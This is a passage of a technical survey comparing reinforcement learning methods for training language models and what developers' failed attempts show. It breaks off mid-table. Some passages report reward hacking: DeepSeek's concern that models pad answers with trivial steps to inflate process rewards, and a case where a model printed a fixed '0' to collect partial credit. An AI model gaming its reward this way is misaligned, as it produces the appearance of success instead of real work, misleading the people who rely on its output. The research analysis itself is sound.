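The academic tests gave both methods the same data, but PPO takes more computation. A developer that chose DPO could spend the savings on more preference data, or on collecting it again from a newer model, as Meta did. So even if PPO does better with the same data, DPO may do better with the same budget. The tests also used models far smaller than Meta's largest, which had 405 billion parameters. They give good reason to doubt that DPO is generally superior, but they don't show that Meta chose badly.

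For reasoning models, the comparison has since shifted to different forms of online reinforcement learning, including PPO. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of PPO called VAPO, which trains the value model before reinforcement learning starts. VAPO outperformed both GRPO and DAPO, a popular modification of GRPO, and ByteDance has used it to train large models. The value model that GRPO's users had discarded was apparently worth keeping, at least for a developer willing to pay for the extra compute and train it well.

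### Separating speed from the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of reinforcement learning choices so far published in such detail, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They wanted to know whether a method that looks better in a short run stays better in a long one. To find out, they fitted this curve to each run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate (the share of sampled answers that are right) after C hours of GPU time, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the highest pass rate the run approaches. C_mid is the GPU time needed to make half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A choice that changes only B or C_mid makes training faster or slower, while one that raises A leads to a better model if training runs long enough.

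Their own figures for two batch sizes show why this matters. With 768 answers per batch, A is 61.0%, C_mid is 2,542 hours and B is 1.92. With 2,048, A is 64.5%, C_mid is 10,909 hours and B is 1.70. If both runs started from a pass rate of 30% (an assumption made here for illustration), the curves would give these results:

| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 42.8% |
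| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

A developer who stopped the test at 8,000 hours would see the smaller batch well ahead and choose it, but it would be the worse choice for a long run.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 problems from the training set and sampled 16 answers to each after every 100 steps. They usually fitted the curve to the first half of a run and checked it against the second. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the next 50,000. The type of curve mattered. A power law, which is typically used for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually get every problem right, but its accuracy levelled off near 65%.

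They began with a baseline similar to GRPO and changed one thing at a time. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. Training systems use different software to generate answers and to update the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This distorts the ratios that the algorithm uses to weight tokens. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

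Changing the loss function also raised the performance ceiling. DAPO, like GRPO, ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update. GSPO applies its limit to whole answers. CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, keeps every token but caps its weight. Both GSPO and CISPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training. Longer answers raised the ceiling too, but slowed early progress.

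Other popular choices mainly affected speed or hardly mattered. Three ways of normalizing advantages gave similar results, as did sampling from 8 to 32 answers per question with the total batch size held constant. The researchers are not entirely consistent, because they list the data curriculum among the choices that mostly affect speed but also report that removing questions the model had already mastered raised the ceiling.

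Next they combined the best options in a recipe called ScaleRL, then switched one component at a time back to its baseline version, training every variant for 16,000 hours. The ceilings all ended up within about two points of each other, which was the margin of error they had estimated from three repeats of the same recipe. The precision fix, which had added nine points to the baseline, made little difference here. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss left the ceiling about the same and reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. If C_mid stayed the same, reaching 90% of the total gain would take about 16% more computing time.

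This controlled experiment shows the bundle problem again. A developer would call the precision fix essential after testing it on a weak pipeline, but might leave it out after testing it on a strong one. Leaving it out could be a mistake, because the fix helped again when the researchers trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

### Famous recipes on the same model

Khatri and colleagues also rebuilt four published recipes and ran them on the same 8-billion-parameter model: DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, DAPO, and the recipes for MiniMax-M1 and Mistral's first reasoning models, Magistral. ScaleRL reached a higher ceiling than all four. The GRPO recipe, the best known of them, became unstable after about 6,000 hours, as more answers ran past the length limit.

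That result counts against GRPO as a default for long runs on small models, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek made a mistake. Fewer than 2% of Scout's answers were cut off throughout training, which suggests that larger models have less trouble with length, and R1 is many times larger than the model in this test. The competing recipes were also reconstructions by the team that designed the winner, ScaleRL, though the team gave DAPO and MiniMax-M1 larger batches than ScaleRL, which if anything favoured them.

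Some of the results depended on tuning. The clipping range that Zheng and colleagues had published for GSPO worked poorly, and the researchers had to search for a better one, which was roughly ten times wider. With the published range, they would have underrated GSPO. Changing the upper clipping limit changed DAPO's ceiling, whereas CISPO performed about equally well across all the values they tried. The result of a test under equal conditions can therefore depend on which method the default settings suit, as with λ in DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO. Needing less tuning is a real advantage, but it doesn't mean a method has a higher ceiling.

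The study also complicates the case for GSPO, which Zheng and colleagues had promoted as a fix for instability in mixture-of-experts models. Several of the study's GSPO runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug in their code and found none. GSPO may well be stable in Qwen's own pipeline, but a developer using a different one can't assume it will be stable there too.

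### Popular tricks in one framework

Published advice on reinforcement learning often conflicts. For example, GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of answers, while REINFORCE++ normalizes them across the whole batch, and each approach has a paper that recommends it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, suspected that differences in models, data and settings explained much of the disagreement. They tested the techniques separately in Alibaba's ROLL framework, on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each size, they used a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned model, which had also been post-trained. They trained on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

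One of the tricks was clip-higher, which raises the limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one update, typically from 20% to 28%. This is meant to keep the model exploring by letting unlikely tokens become more common. It helped the aligned models, but on the base models it had little effect on exploration and lowered accuracy. The best limit was 32%, the highest value tested, for the 4-billion-parameter model and 28% for the larger one. All seven frameworks that Pan tracked offer clip-higher, and the first added it a day after its publication.

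Loss averaging showed the reverse pattern. GRPO averages the loss within each answer first, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer, while DAPO gives every token equal weight. Equal weighting helped the base models, especially on hard problems, but GRPO's averaging was usually better for the aligned models. Five of Pan's seven frameworks include equal weighting. TRL uses it by default, so a TRL user who trains an aligned model may be using the worse option without having chosen it.

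A third trick, overlong filtering, ignores answers that the length limit cuts off, so that the model isn't penalized for an unfinished solution. It clearly helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but helped much less at 20,000. With the higher limit, more of the cut-off answers were repeating themselves endlessly, and ignoring those helped little.

Liu and colleagues then combined just two techniques, equal token weighting and a mixed form of normalization, and called the result Lite PPO, though unlike PPO it has no value model. On the base models, it beat both GRPO and DAPO, which has more components. This is decent evidence that small base models don't need all of DAPO's parts. The evidence for Lite PPO itself is weaker, because the researchers picked its two techniques using the same benchmarks on which it then won. They also warn that other model families may behave differently. Training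 raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2%, which left little room for one method to beat another.

Lite PPO and ScaleRL both won the comparisons that their own designers ran, and neither study tested one against the other.

### Does the normalization matter?

GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation, which doubles them when the model gets four of eight answers right and triples them when it gets seven right. Very easy and very hard questions therefore gain influence relative to those of medium difficulty. Dr. GRPO, a correction published in March 2025, treats this as a bias and leaves out the division. It also fixes a separate bias related to answer length.

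Mistral's tests did not show that the first bias is a serious problem, although the availability of Dr. GRPO in six of Pan's seven frameworks could suggest that it is. In *Magistral* (2025), the company compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation of a larger minibatch, and not dividing at all. It found no significant difference in benchmark scores or in how answer length grew during training, and chose the minibatch version. Khatri and colleagues got much the same result at 8 billion parameters.

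Liu and colleagues did find that removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and the model more accurate on easy data, but it made little difference on hard data. On easy data, the model gets nearly every answer right, so the standard deviation becomes tiny and dividing by it produces enormous updates.

Mistral's choice of problems may explain why its researchers saw no effect. They had the model attempt each problem 16 times and discarded those it never solved or solved too easily, which helped cut the mathematics set from 699,000 problems to 38,000. If a model gets between 25% and 75% of its answers to each problem right, the standard deviation stays between 0.43 and 0.5. Dividing by it then changes the relative weight of two problems by at most about 15%, so the correction would have made little difference.

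Mistral also did not test Dr. GRPO as a whole. Pan classifies the method as a remedy for length bias, which Mistral had already addressed by dividing the loss by the total length of all the answers in a group. Dr. GRPO could therefore be widely available because its length correction is useful. Mistral's result shows only that the other correction, though popular, made no visible difference in one well-filtered setup.

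### How often adoption picked the winner

The table sets eight choices that developers or frameworks adopted against the results of these comparisons.

| Choice | Adopted by | Result in the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO instead of PPO | Meta, for Llama 3.1 | Behind PPO in both 2024 studies, with equal data |
| GRPO recipe | DeepSeek, for R1 | Lower ceiling than ScaleRL, and unstable in a long run |
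| GSPO | Qwen, and seven frameworks | Ahead of DAPO's loss, but prone to diverge |
| CISPO | MiniMax, and six frameworks | Highest ceiling of three losses, and easy to tune |
| Higher precision in the final layer | MiniMax | Large gain on a weak recipe, little on a strong one at 8 billion parameters |
| Clip-higher | Mistral, and seven frameworks | Better for aligned models only |
| Equal token weighting | Five frameworks | Better for base models only |
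| No division by the standard deviation | Six frameworks, within Dr. GRPO | No clear difference in two studies, better on easy data in a third |

Only CISPO won fairly clearly, but within ScaleRL its lead over DAPO's loss shrank to a difference in speed. DPO and the GRPO recipe lost, though under conditions that differed from their developers' own. The other five methods helped in some settings but not in others. Adoption was better evidence that a method could work somewhere than that it was the best available.

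Among the 13 recent methods that at least three of Pan's frameworks include, CISPO also took the longest to reach a framework, at up to 135 days compared with three for GSPO. TRL added CISPO even later, in a commit named after a large comparison study, so the evidence seems to have come before adoption in that case.

Eight cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and they are not a random sample. Researchers tend to test methods that are already popular, since few teams would spend 16,000 GPU-hours on one that nobody uses. The likelihood ratio also depends on how the methods that developers passed over would have performed, which is mostly unknown because almost none of the general methods that Pan's seven frameworks left out have been through a comparison on this scale.

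## What do published accounts of failed attempts contain?

Developers occasionally describe methods they tried and dropped, and these accounts are the best public evidence about those methods. They vary widely in length and detail. DeepSeek's is about a page long and contains no measurements, while Mistral's includes model sizes and results. One independent researcher has published a book of more than 600 pages about failed training runs.

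### DeepSeek and process reward models

The first version of DeepSeek's R1 report, from January 2025, had a section called "Unsuccessful Attempts" in its main text. For the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek moved the section to page 56 of the supplement. The section covers process reward models (PRMs) and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the researchers tried early in development.

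Process reward models (PRMs) are appealing because checking only the final answer can't distinguish a solution that goes wrong in the last line from one that was wrong from the start. DeepSeek's researchers call the approach reasonable but describe three problems with it.

The developers found it hard to define a reasoning step. In school algebra, each line can count as one, but general reasoning has no such unit. In one paragraph, a model might try an idea, find a mistake and start again, which could count as one step or five.

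They also found it hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labelling by a model may not work well, and labelling by people doesn't scale. Suppose a model solving x² = 9 writes x = 3, and three lines later adds that −3 also works. Someone labelling the first line has to decide whether it is a mistake or half of a right answer.

Finally, DeepSeek writes that a learned process reward model (PRM) "inevitably leads to reward hacking". If the PRM's step scores are added up, for example, a model could raise its reward by padding its answer with trivial steps. DeepSeek would then have to retrain the PRM, which takes computing power and complicates the pipeline.

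Reward hacking also affects neural reward models other than PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the researchers avoided all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored whole answers or single steps, because they had seen such models hacked in large-scale training. The paper's example of reward hacking comes from the helpfulness reward model, and it gives no example for a PRM.

Despite the problems it listed, DeepSeek found that PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. In reinforcement learning, it found their advantages limited compared with the extra computation, which implies some benefit. The extra computation could have been large. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that used only reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. A rule has to check only the end of each answer, whereas a PRM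 would have to read all of it, up to tens of thousands of tokens.

### DeepSeek and tree search

DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero inspired the second attempt, which aimed to help the model make better use of extra computation when answering a question. DeepSeek's researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags so that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) could work on them separately. They ran the search on a collection of questions, using a pretrained value model to choose which partial solutions to extend. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

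This loop should improve itself, because a better value model leads to better searches, which produce better training data, but DeepSeek ran into two obstacles.

One problem was the size of the search space, which is far larger for text than for chess. The researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck in a local optimum, a solution better than its near neighbours but not the best available. For example, suppose a solution takes 20 steps and each step has ten reasonable continuations, giving 10^20 routes. Keeping only three continuations at each step cuts this to about 3.5 billion. But if those three include a good one 90% of the time, the search stays on a good route for all 20 steps only about 12% of the time.

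The other obstacle was training a value model that could evaluate such small steps, which the researchers found hard. The value model guides every step, so its errors affect everything the search produces. Without a better one, the loop could not keep improving the language model.

DeepSeek's argument for GRPO over PPO is based partly on the same difficulty, since PPO also needs a value model that can judge half-written answers. A reader who counts the rejections of MCTS and PPO as separate evidence against value models may therefore be counting one weakness twice. That weakness could even come from how DeepSeek trained value models at the time.

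DeepSeek again does not rule out the method. Its researchers write that MCTS can improve answers at inference, when the finished model is in use, if a pretrained value model guides it. They suggest combining it with R1, as they did with majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers. Majority voting raised R1's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 79.8% to 86.7%, but the researchers give no such figure for MCTS.

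### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek's account includes no scores for either method, no model sizes, no budgets and no dates beyond "the early stages". It also omits how the researchers built their PRM and how many versions they tried. DeepSeek reported comparable details elsewhere in the same supplement, where its comparison of PPO and GRPO includes the model, the benchmark and the λ values. The model size would be especially useful because DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning runs on small models failed even without a PRM or a search.

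The missing numbers matter to anyone deciding whether to try a PRM, because DeepSeek's description would fit either a small gain or a large one. If a PRM improved accuracy by half a point and doubled the cost of training, almost nobody should use it. With a four-point improvement at that same doubled cost, DeepSeek might still have reasonably preferred to spend the money on a longer run, but a developer whose longer runs had stopped helping might want the PRM.

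DeepSeek's section consists almost entirely of reasons, and an outsider can't easily fill in what it leaves out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out that code versions, experiment logs and publication dates can confirm the order of events in a project and the evidence behind them, but not the researchers' reasons. People also have limited access to their own past reasoning.

The researchers warn that their failures do not show that these approaches are "incapable of developing effective reasoning models". The section supports only the narrower claim that a strong team tried some version of each method and decided not to continue.

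### Mistral's measured failures

Mistral published *Magistral* in June 2025, and its section on unsuccessful approaches is much easier to evaluate.

In one experiment, Mistral changed the reward for programming problems. It ran each program on 20 tests and normally gave the main reward only if the program passed them all. On hard problems every answer in a group may fail, which gives GRPO no signal to learn from, so Mistral discarded such groups. The experiment instead rewarded the fraction of tests passed. If four programs pass 18, 12, 5 and none of the 20 tests, the all-or-nothing rule gives none of them the main reward, while the proportional rule gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.25 and 0, so the model can learn from the differences.

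A 250-step test on a 24-billion-parameter model compared the two rewards. The proportional reward made training faster and discarded a third as much data. But the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and the length of its answers increased more slowly.

Mistral suggests that partial credit may encourage wrong solutions. The program that passes 18 tests might, for instance, use a method that is too slow for large inputs, which small improvements would never fix. This explanation is plausible, but Mistral did not test it.

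The comparison gave both runs the same number of steps, not the same amount of generated text. Mistral gives the ratio between the two discard rates but not the rates themselves. If they were 60% and 20%, filling a batch with 100 useful groups would take 250 groups under the all-or-nothing rule and 125 under the proportional one. The proportional run could then have taken up to twice as many steps for the same amount of generated text, which might have closed the gap. If the rates were 15% and 5%, the proportional rule would need only about 11% fewer groups.

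A 2% difference is also small. Khatri and colleagues estimated a margin of error of about two points for their own runs, though on a different test. The slower growth in answer length is probably better evidence for Mistral's decision, because it found elsewhere in the report that rewards rose steadily with length. The experiment gives a moderately good reason to prefer the all-or-nothing reward in Mistral's setup and a fairly weak one in other setups.

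Mistral's other main failed attempt was an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that rewards higher entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.08 bits. If entropy falls too far, the model gives nearly the same answer every time and stops exploring.

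Mistral tested an entropy bonus on 3-billion-parameter models. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data was only mathematics, but the bonus made entropy rise out of control when the data mixed mathematics and code. Clip-higher, which loosens the limit on increases in a token's probability, worked better on both datasets, so Mistral used it instead.

This is good evidence that one size of bonus doesn't suit every dataset, which is a drawback for a developer whose data changes during training. It doesn't show that a bonus tuned for each dataset would fail. Clip-higher also needed tuning. Mistral calls careful tuning of the limit crucial, and adjusted the limit between 26% and 28% during the main run.

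Mistral also dropped the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference copy. The researchers found that the penalty mostly held training back and did not justify the resources needed to keep the copy. They tried using a moving average of the model's own weights as the reference, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit. They give no measurements for either decision. Pan found that four of 13 technical reports on large open-weight models also describe removing the penalty. This agreement is some evidence for removing it, but the decisions may not be independent, since Mistral cites an earlier paper that reached the same conclusion.

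### Tülu 3's failures, inside and outside the section about them

The Tülu 3 team gives no scores for its failed attempt at online DPO, but it describes the setup in enough detail to show that it tested a variant. The original version uses a language model to judge pairs of new answers. The team instead used a trained reward model so that it could run larger experiments. It trained the reward model on general preference data and then on mathematics.

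The team tried various sampling temperatures and KL penalties, but scores improved little or not at all on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fell on MATH. The team did not pursue the method much further, and suggested that other sampling methods or reward model designs might work better. The choice of judge may well matter, since the Apertus team later succeeded using a language model as the judge.

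The judge was also a problem in rejection sampling, which improved results little for the computation it required. The team noticed that publicly available models often struggled to pick the best response, and that results were much better when the judge could choose the original response as well as the new ones. Both observations suggest that poor judging limited the gains, so a developer with a better judge could reasonably expect a different result.

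The report's most informative failures are outside this section, in its comparison of preference-training algorithms. The team tried four algorithms on an early fine-tuned model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. Two were variants of DPO: SimPO, which needs no reference model, and length-normalized DPO, which adjusts for the length of each answer.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Average scores |
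|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The team adopted length-normalized DPO, the only algorithm that beat the starting model. Only two of its six runs did so, and the best run scored 10.5 points more than the worst. If the team had tried only two of those six settings, chosen at random, it would have had a 40% chance of seeing no improvement and might have dropped the algorithm. The team says it tuned this algorithm further because early results were good. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it meant the other algorithms were tried with fewer settings.

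The team later compared PPO with DPO in more depth. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines. DPO took four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The team varied PPO's KL penalty and learning-rate warm-up, but trained the reward model only once and did not tune it. They also kept PPO's λ at 0.95, the setting at which PPO did badly in DeepSeek's test on a different task. They acknowledged that more tuning or computation could improve PPO's results.

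Tülu 3 used DPO for learning from preferences because it took less compute than PPO, but still used PPO in the next stage, where rules checked the answers. It would therefore be accurate to say that Tülu 3 dropped PPO only for the preference stage.

### Failures in footnotes, code and logs

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, complains that published reports "only show what worked". Its rule for new methods is "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps". A change passes if it improves the capabilities the team cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as speed or stability, without hurting performance too much.

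This rule is good for building a model, but it makes rejections hard to interpret. A team that follows it will drop harmful methods, harmless ones, and helpful ones if the test is too small to detect the benefit. Hugging Face also advises against exhaustive searches over settings, so a team may try a new method with only a few settings.

Many negative results appear outside sections with "unsuccessful" in the title. Hugging Face's release post, *SmolLM3*, reports in a single sentence that training on more books, code repositories and long web pages did not improve performance on long documents.

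*Olmo 3* (2025), a later report from the Allen Institute for AI, has several such remarks. Before post-training, the team trained the model on long documents. To choose them, it tested filters based on how much a document's words depend on text much earlier in it. None beat a simpler filter that drops the documents a compression program shrinks the most and the least, so the team used that one. At an earlier training stage, the team averaged the weights of two 32-billion-parameter models, which scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and got a model that scored 69.7. According to a footnote, initial experiments at 7 billion parameters showed no similar gain, so the team used a single run at that size. Someone who read only the footnote might conclude that averaging doesn't work, although the team adopted it for the larger model.

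Some reports mention a rejected method as an alternative to the developer's own. Pan checked the 13 reports on large models for 13 widely available methods and found only two cases of a developer trying one and not keeping it. MiniMax tried clip-higher for its M1 model, and the developers of Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model, tried truncated importance sampling. This method caps a token's weight when the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model assign the token different probabilities.

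Both reports introduced a new method for the same problem. MiniMax proposed CISPO, and the Ring-1T team proposed masking, which leaves out the tokens in question. Either method may be better, and CISPO did well in the comparison by Khatri and colleagues. But developers who want to show that their own method works have less reason to tune the one they compare it with.

Developers of training frameworks also leave records of failed attempts, because they discuss code changes in public. Pan describes a developer of NeMo-RL, Nvidia's framework, who wrote a correction to the KL penalty in June 2025 and withdrew it after experiments showed no gain. A year later, the framework's developers adopted the correction for every run that uses the penalty. A correction can be mathematically right and still make no visible difference in a particular experiment.

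The fullest account, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), comes from outside the large laboratories. It describes reinforcement learning experiments on one or a few GPUs and is organized around the runs that failed. One chapter covers the failure of GDPO, a method for training on several rewards at once, and an appendix contains annotated logs from four GDPO runs. Three of Pan's seven frameworks include GDPO. Verma gives every number an evidence label and the location of the run's records.

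Verma also corrects some of the book's own earlier results. In one case, a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when Verma used 500. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points with 36 questions and about 2 points with 500, so a team that stopped at 36 could easily have dropped the better method. The book's small budget limits what its failures can show about large runs, but readers can see what Verma did.

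### The cases side by side

DeepSeek, Mistral and the Tülu 3 team each explain why they dropped a method, but they say much less about how hard they tried to make it work.

| Attempt | Scale | Baseline | Tuning reported | Metric and result | Reason given | Narrowest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: PRM in reinforcement learning | Not given | Not given | None | None | Limited advantage for the added computation | DeepSeek's version wasn't worth its cost to DeepSeek |
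| DeepSeek: repeated training on MCTS results | Not given | Not given | A limit on extending each node | None | Huge search space, and a value model that was hard to train | DeepSeek couldn't get this loop to keep improving the model |
| Mistral: reward for the fraction of tests passed | 24 billion parameters, 250 steps | All-or-nothing reward | None | LiveCodeBench, 2% lower | No performance gain | It did slightly worse after the same number of steps |
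| Mistral: entropy bonus | 3 billion parameters | Clip-higher | One coefficient on two datasets | Entropy, which fell on one dataset and rose too far on the other | Unstable across datasets | That coefficient didn't suit both datasets |
| Tülu 3: online DPO | 200,000 episodes | The DPO model it started from | Various temperatures and KL penalties | Little or no gain on GSM8K, a loss on MATH | Limited gains | It didn't help that model with that reward model |
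| Tülu 3: rejection sampling | Not given | Not given | With and without the original response as a candidate | No scores | Minimal gains for the computation | It wasn't worth the cost with the judges the team used |
| Tülu 3: SimPO | Early fine-tuned model | The same model without preference training | Two settings | Average score of 52.9 at best, against 55.7 | Average below the starting model's | Those two settings made that model worse |
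| Tülu 3: PPO for preferences | 28 hours on two machines | DPO, four hours on one machine | KL penalty and warm-up, but not the reward model | Average score slightly lower | Cost | PPO with an untuned reward model nearly matched DPO but cost far more |

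## Does dropping a method show that it fails?

Dropping a method does not by itself show that it fails. Some methods that developers dropped later worked for another team, or for the same team in a different form. In other cases, later tests supported the original decision. How much a decision to drop a method shows depends largely on why the developer stopped and how good the test was that the method failed.

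### Small models

Early in the work on R1, DeepSeek's researchers tried reinforcement learning on two small base models, one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, the team's main validation test. As their answers grew longer, the models started repeating themselves and reasoned no better. The team then moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports substantial gains. R1-Zero, trained from the largest of these models, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024.

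If DeepSeek had stopped after the small models, it would have dropped the method that made R1 famous. Its early failures were weak evidence because they were likely whether or not the method worked on large models. Suppose a method that works on large models has a 90% chance of showing no gain at 7 billion parameters, while a method that never works has a 98% chance. Someone who gave the method a 50% chance of working should lower that estimate only to about 48% after seeing the small model fail.

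The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the same report describes a success with a 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen2-Math-7B, which is specialized in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek doesn't name the 7-billion-parameter model that failed, so the difference between the two outcomes could come from the pretraining data, the length of the run or something else.

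Reinforcement learning has since improved even smaller models a great deal. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 1.5 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks. A small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored 31.2% on AIME 2024. After Nvidia trained it further with reinforcement learning, for 3,000 steps and 24,000 GPU-hours, it scored 51.8%. The three Open-RS models also came from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's small model, but they scored between 29.0% and 30.9%. Anyone who had seen only the Open-RS scores would have thought that reinforcement learning did not help models of this size.

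DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its own small models to show what training on R1's answers could do alone. The researchers expected that adding reinforcement learning would help substantially, though an outsider might have taken its omission as a judgment against it.

### Process supervision

Ten months after DeepSeek explained why it had dropped process reward models (PRMs), it published a mathematics model trained using another model to judge reasoning.

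In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model that could write proofs. Checking the final number with a rule wasn't enough, because many proofs don't end in a number and a model can reach the right one through bad reasoning. So they trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its problems and score it 1 if rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier got a higher reward the closer its score came to a human expert's.

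A verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the problems it listed did not exist. The team therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's rating to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself. The accuracy of the verifier's proof scores did not change.

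The proof-writing model then trained against the verifier. It also had to score its own proof and explain the score. If it followed the required format, its reward was:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its explanation

If the verifier scores a proof 0, a model that also rates it 0 and explains why can still get a reward of 0.24. If the model rates the proof 1, the accuracy term is 1 − |1 − 0| = 0 and it gets no reward.

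As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team kept retraining the verifier. To label new proofs, they ran the verifier many times on each one and used the meta-verifier to check the errors it reported. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Human experts marked the proofs. The model used a lot of computation at inference, and the experiments include no PRM for comparison.

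Like a PRM, DeepSeekMath-V2 aims to reward sound reasoning, but it scores whole proofs, which avoids the need to define a step. The team still faced unreliable judgments and repeated retraining, and decided that the effort was worthwhile for proofs. So the R1 paper's objections to scoring individual steps still stand, but DeepSeek no longer avoids learned reward models for all reasoning tasks.

For tasks that rules can't easily check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the model being trained as its own judge. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations. It mentions no scores for individual steps, so this isn't a return to the PRM either. Self-judging replaced the kind of reward model that DeepSeek had used to make R1 helpful.

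### Tree search

DeepSearch is closer to a method DeepSeek dropped, because it uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in training. At each step, the model proposes several continuations, and the search extends them until they reach an answer or a depth limit. A program checks the answers and gives each one a value of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The search then passes part of that value back to the earlier steps. In a correct 20-step solution, the last step receives 1, the tenth 0.5 and the first 0.1. Because these values come from checked answers, DeepSearch doesn't need the learned value model that DeepSeek struggled to train.

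Wu and colleagues also limited how much they searched. They searched only on problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time, and saved correct solutions for reuse. To choose where to search next, they compared all the open branches of the tree at once, whereas standard MCTS works down from the root each time.

Their first version, plain tree search, lowered the average score of Nvidia's 1.5-billion-parameter model on the six benchmarks from 61.70% to 60.27%. A new rule for updating the values raised it to 61.38%. The model passed its starting score only when the team gave each step its own value as a reward, and further changes raised the score to 62.95%. A team that gave up after the first or second version could have honestly reported that tree search doesn't work in training.

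DeepSearch's final gain is small, but it took only 330 GPU-hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.78% with about the same compute and 62.02% after 1,883 GPU-hours. The researchers report scores for every intermediate version on the same six benchmarks as the final one, so some of the gain may come from choosing what scored well on them. They also tested DeepSearch only on a small model and on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

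DeepSearch brings tree search back into training, but without the value model that was half of DeepSeek's loop. Its success fits DeepSeek's view that the value model was the weak point, though Wu and colleagues did not test DeepSearch with a value model.

### Partial credit for code

Mistral tried a reward based on the fraction of tests a program passes, but dropped it after it did slightly worse than an all-or-nothing reward. Two later studies suggest that Mistral was right about the reward it tried, but that a better version can work.

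In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs in Lua, a language with little training data. In one experiment, a program earned a reward of 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave the wrong output, and 1 if it passed every test. The model learned to collect the smaller reward, often by announcing a "draft" answer and writing a program that ignored the problem and printed something fixed, such as "0".

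Two models trained with this reward solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out contest problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward. On a second benchmark, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0% for the all-or-nothing model. That smaller gap could be partly due to chance, since two more all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

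GRPO's normalization can magnify a reward as small as 0.2. Suppose none of eight programs solves a problem, but four run without an error and earn 0.2 each, while the others earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.1, so those four programs get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if the four had earned 1 each. So on problems the model can't yet solve, a program that just prints "0" can get the same advantage as a correct solution would.

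Mistral's reward was harder to exploit because a program had to pass tests to earn anything. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested almost the same reward on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They gave the model up to four attempts at each problem and showed it the test results after each one.

| Reward | Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
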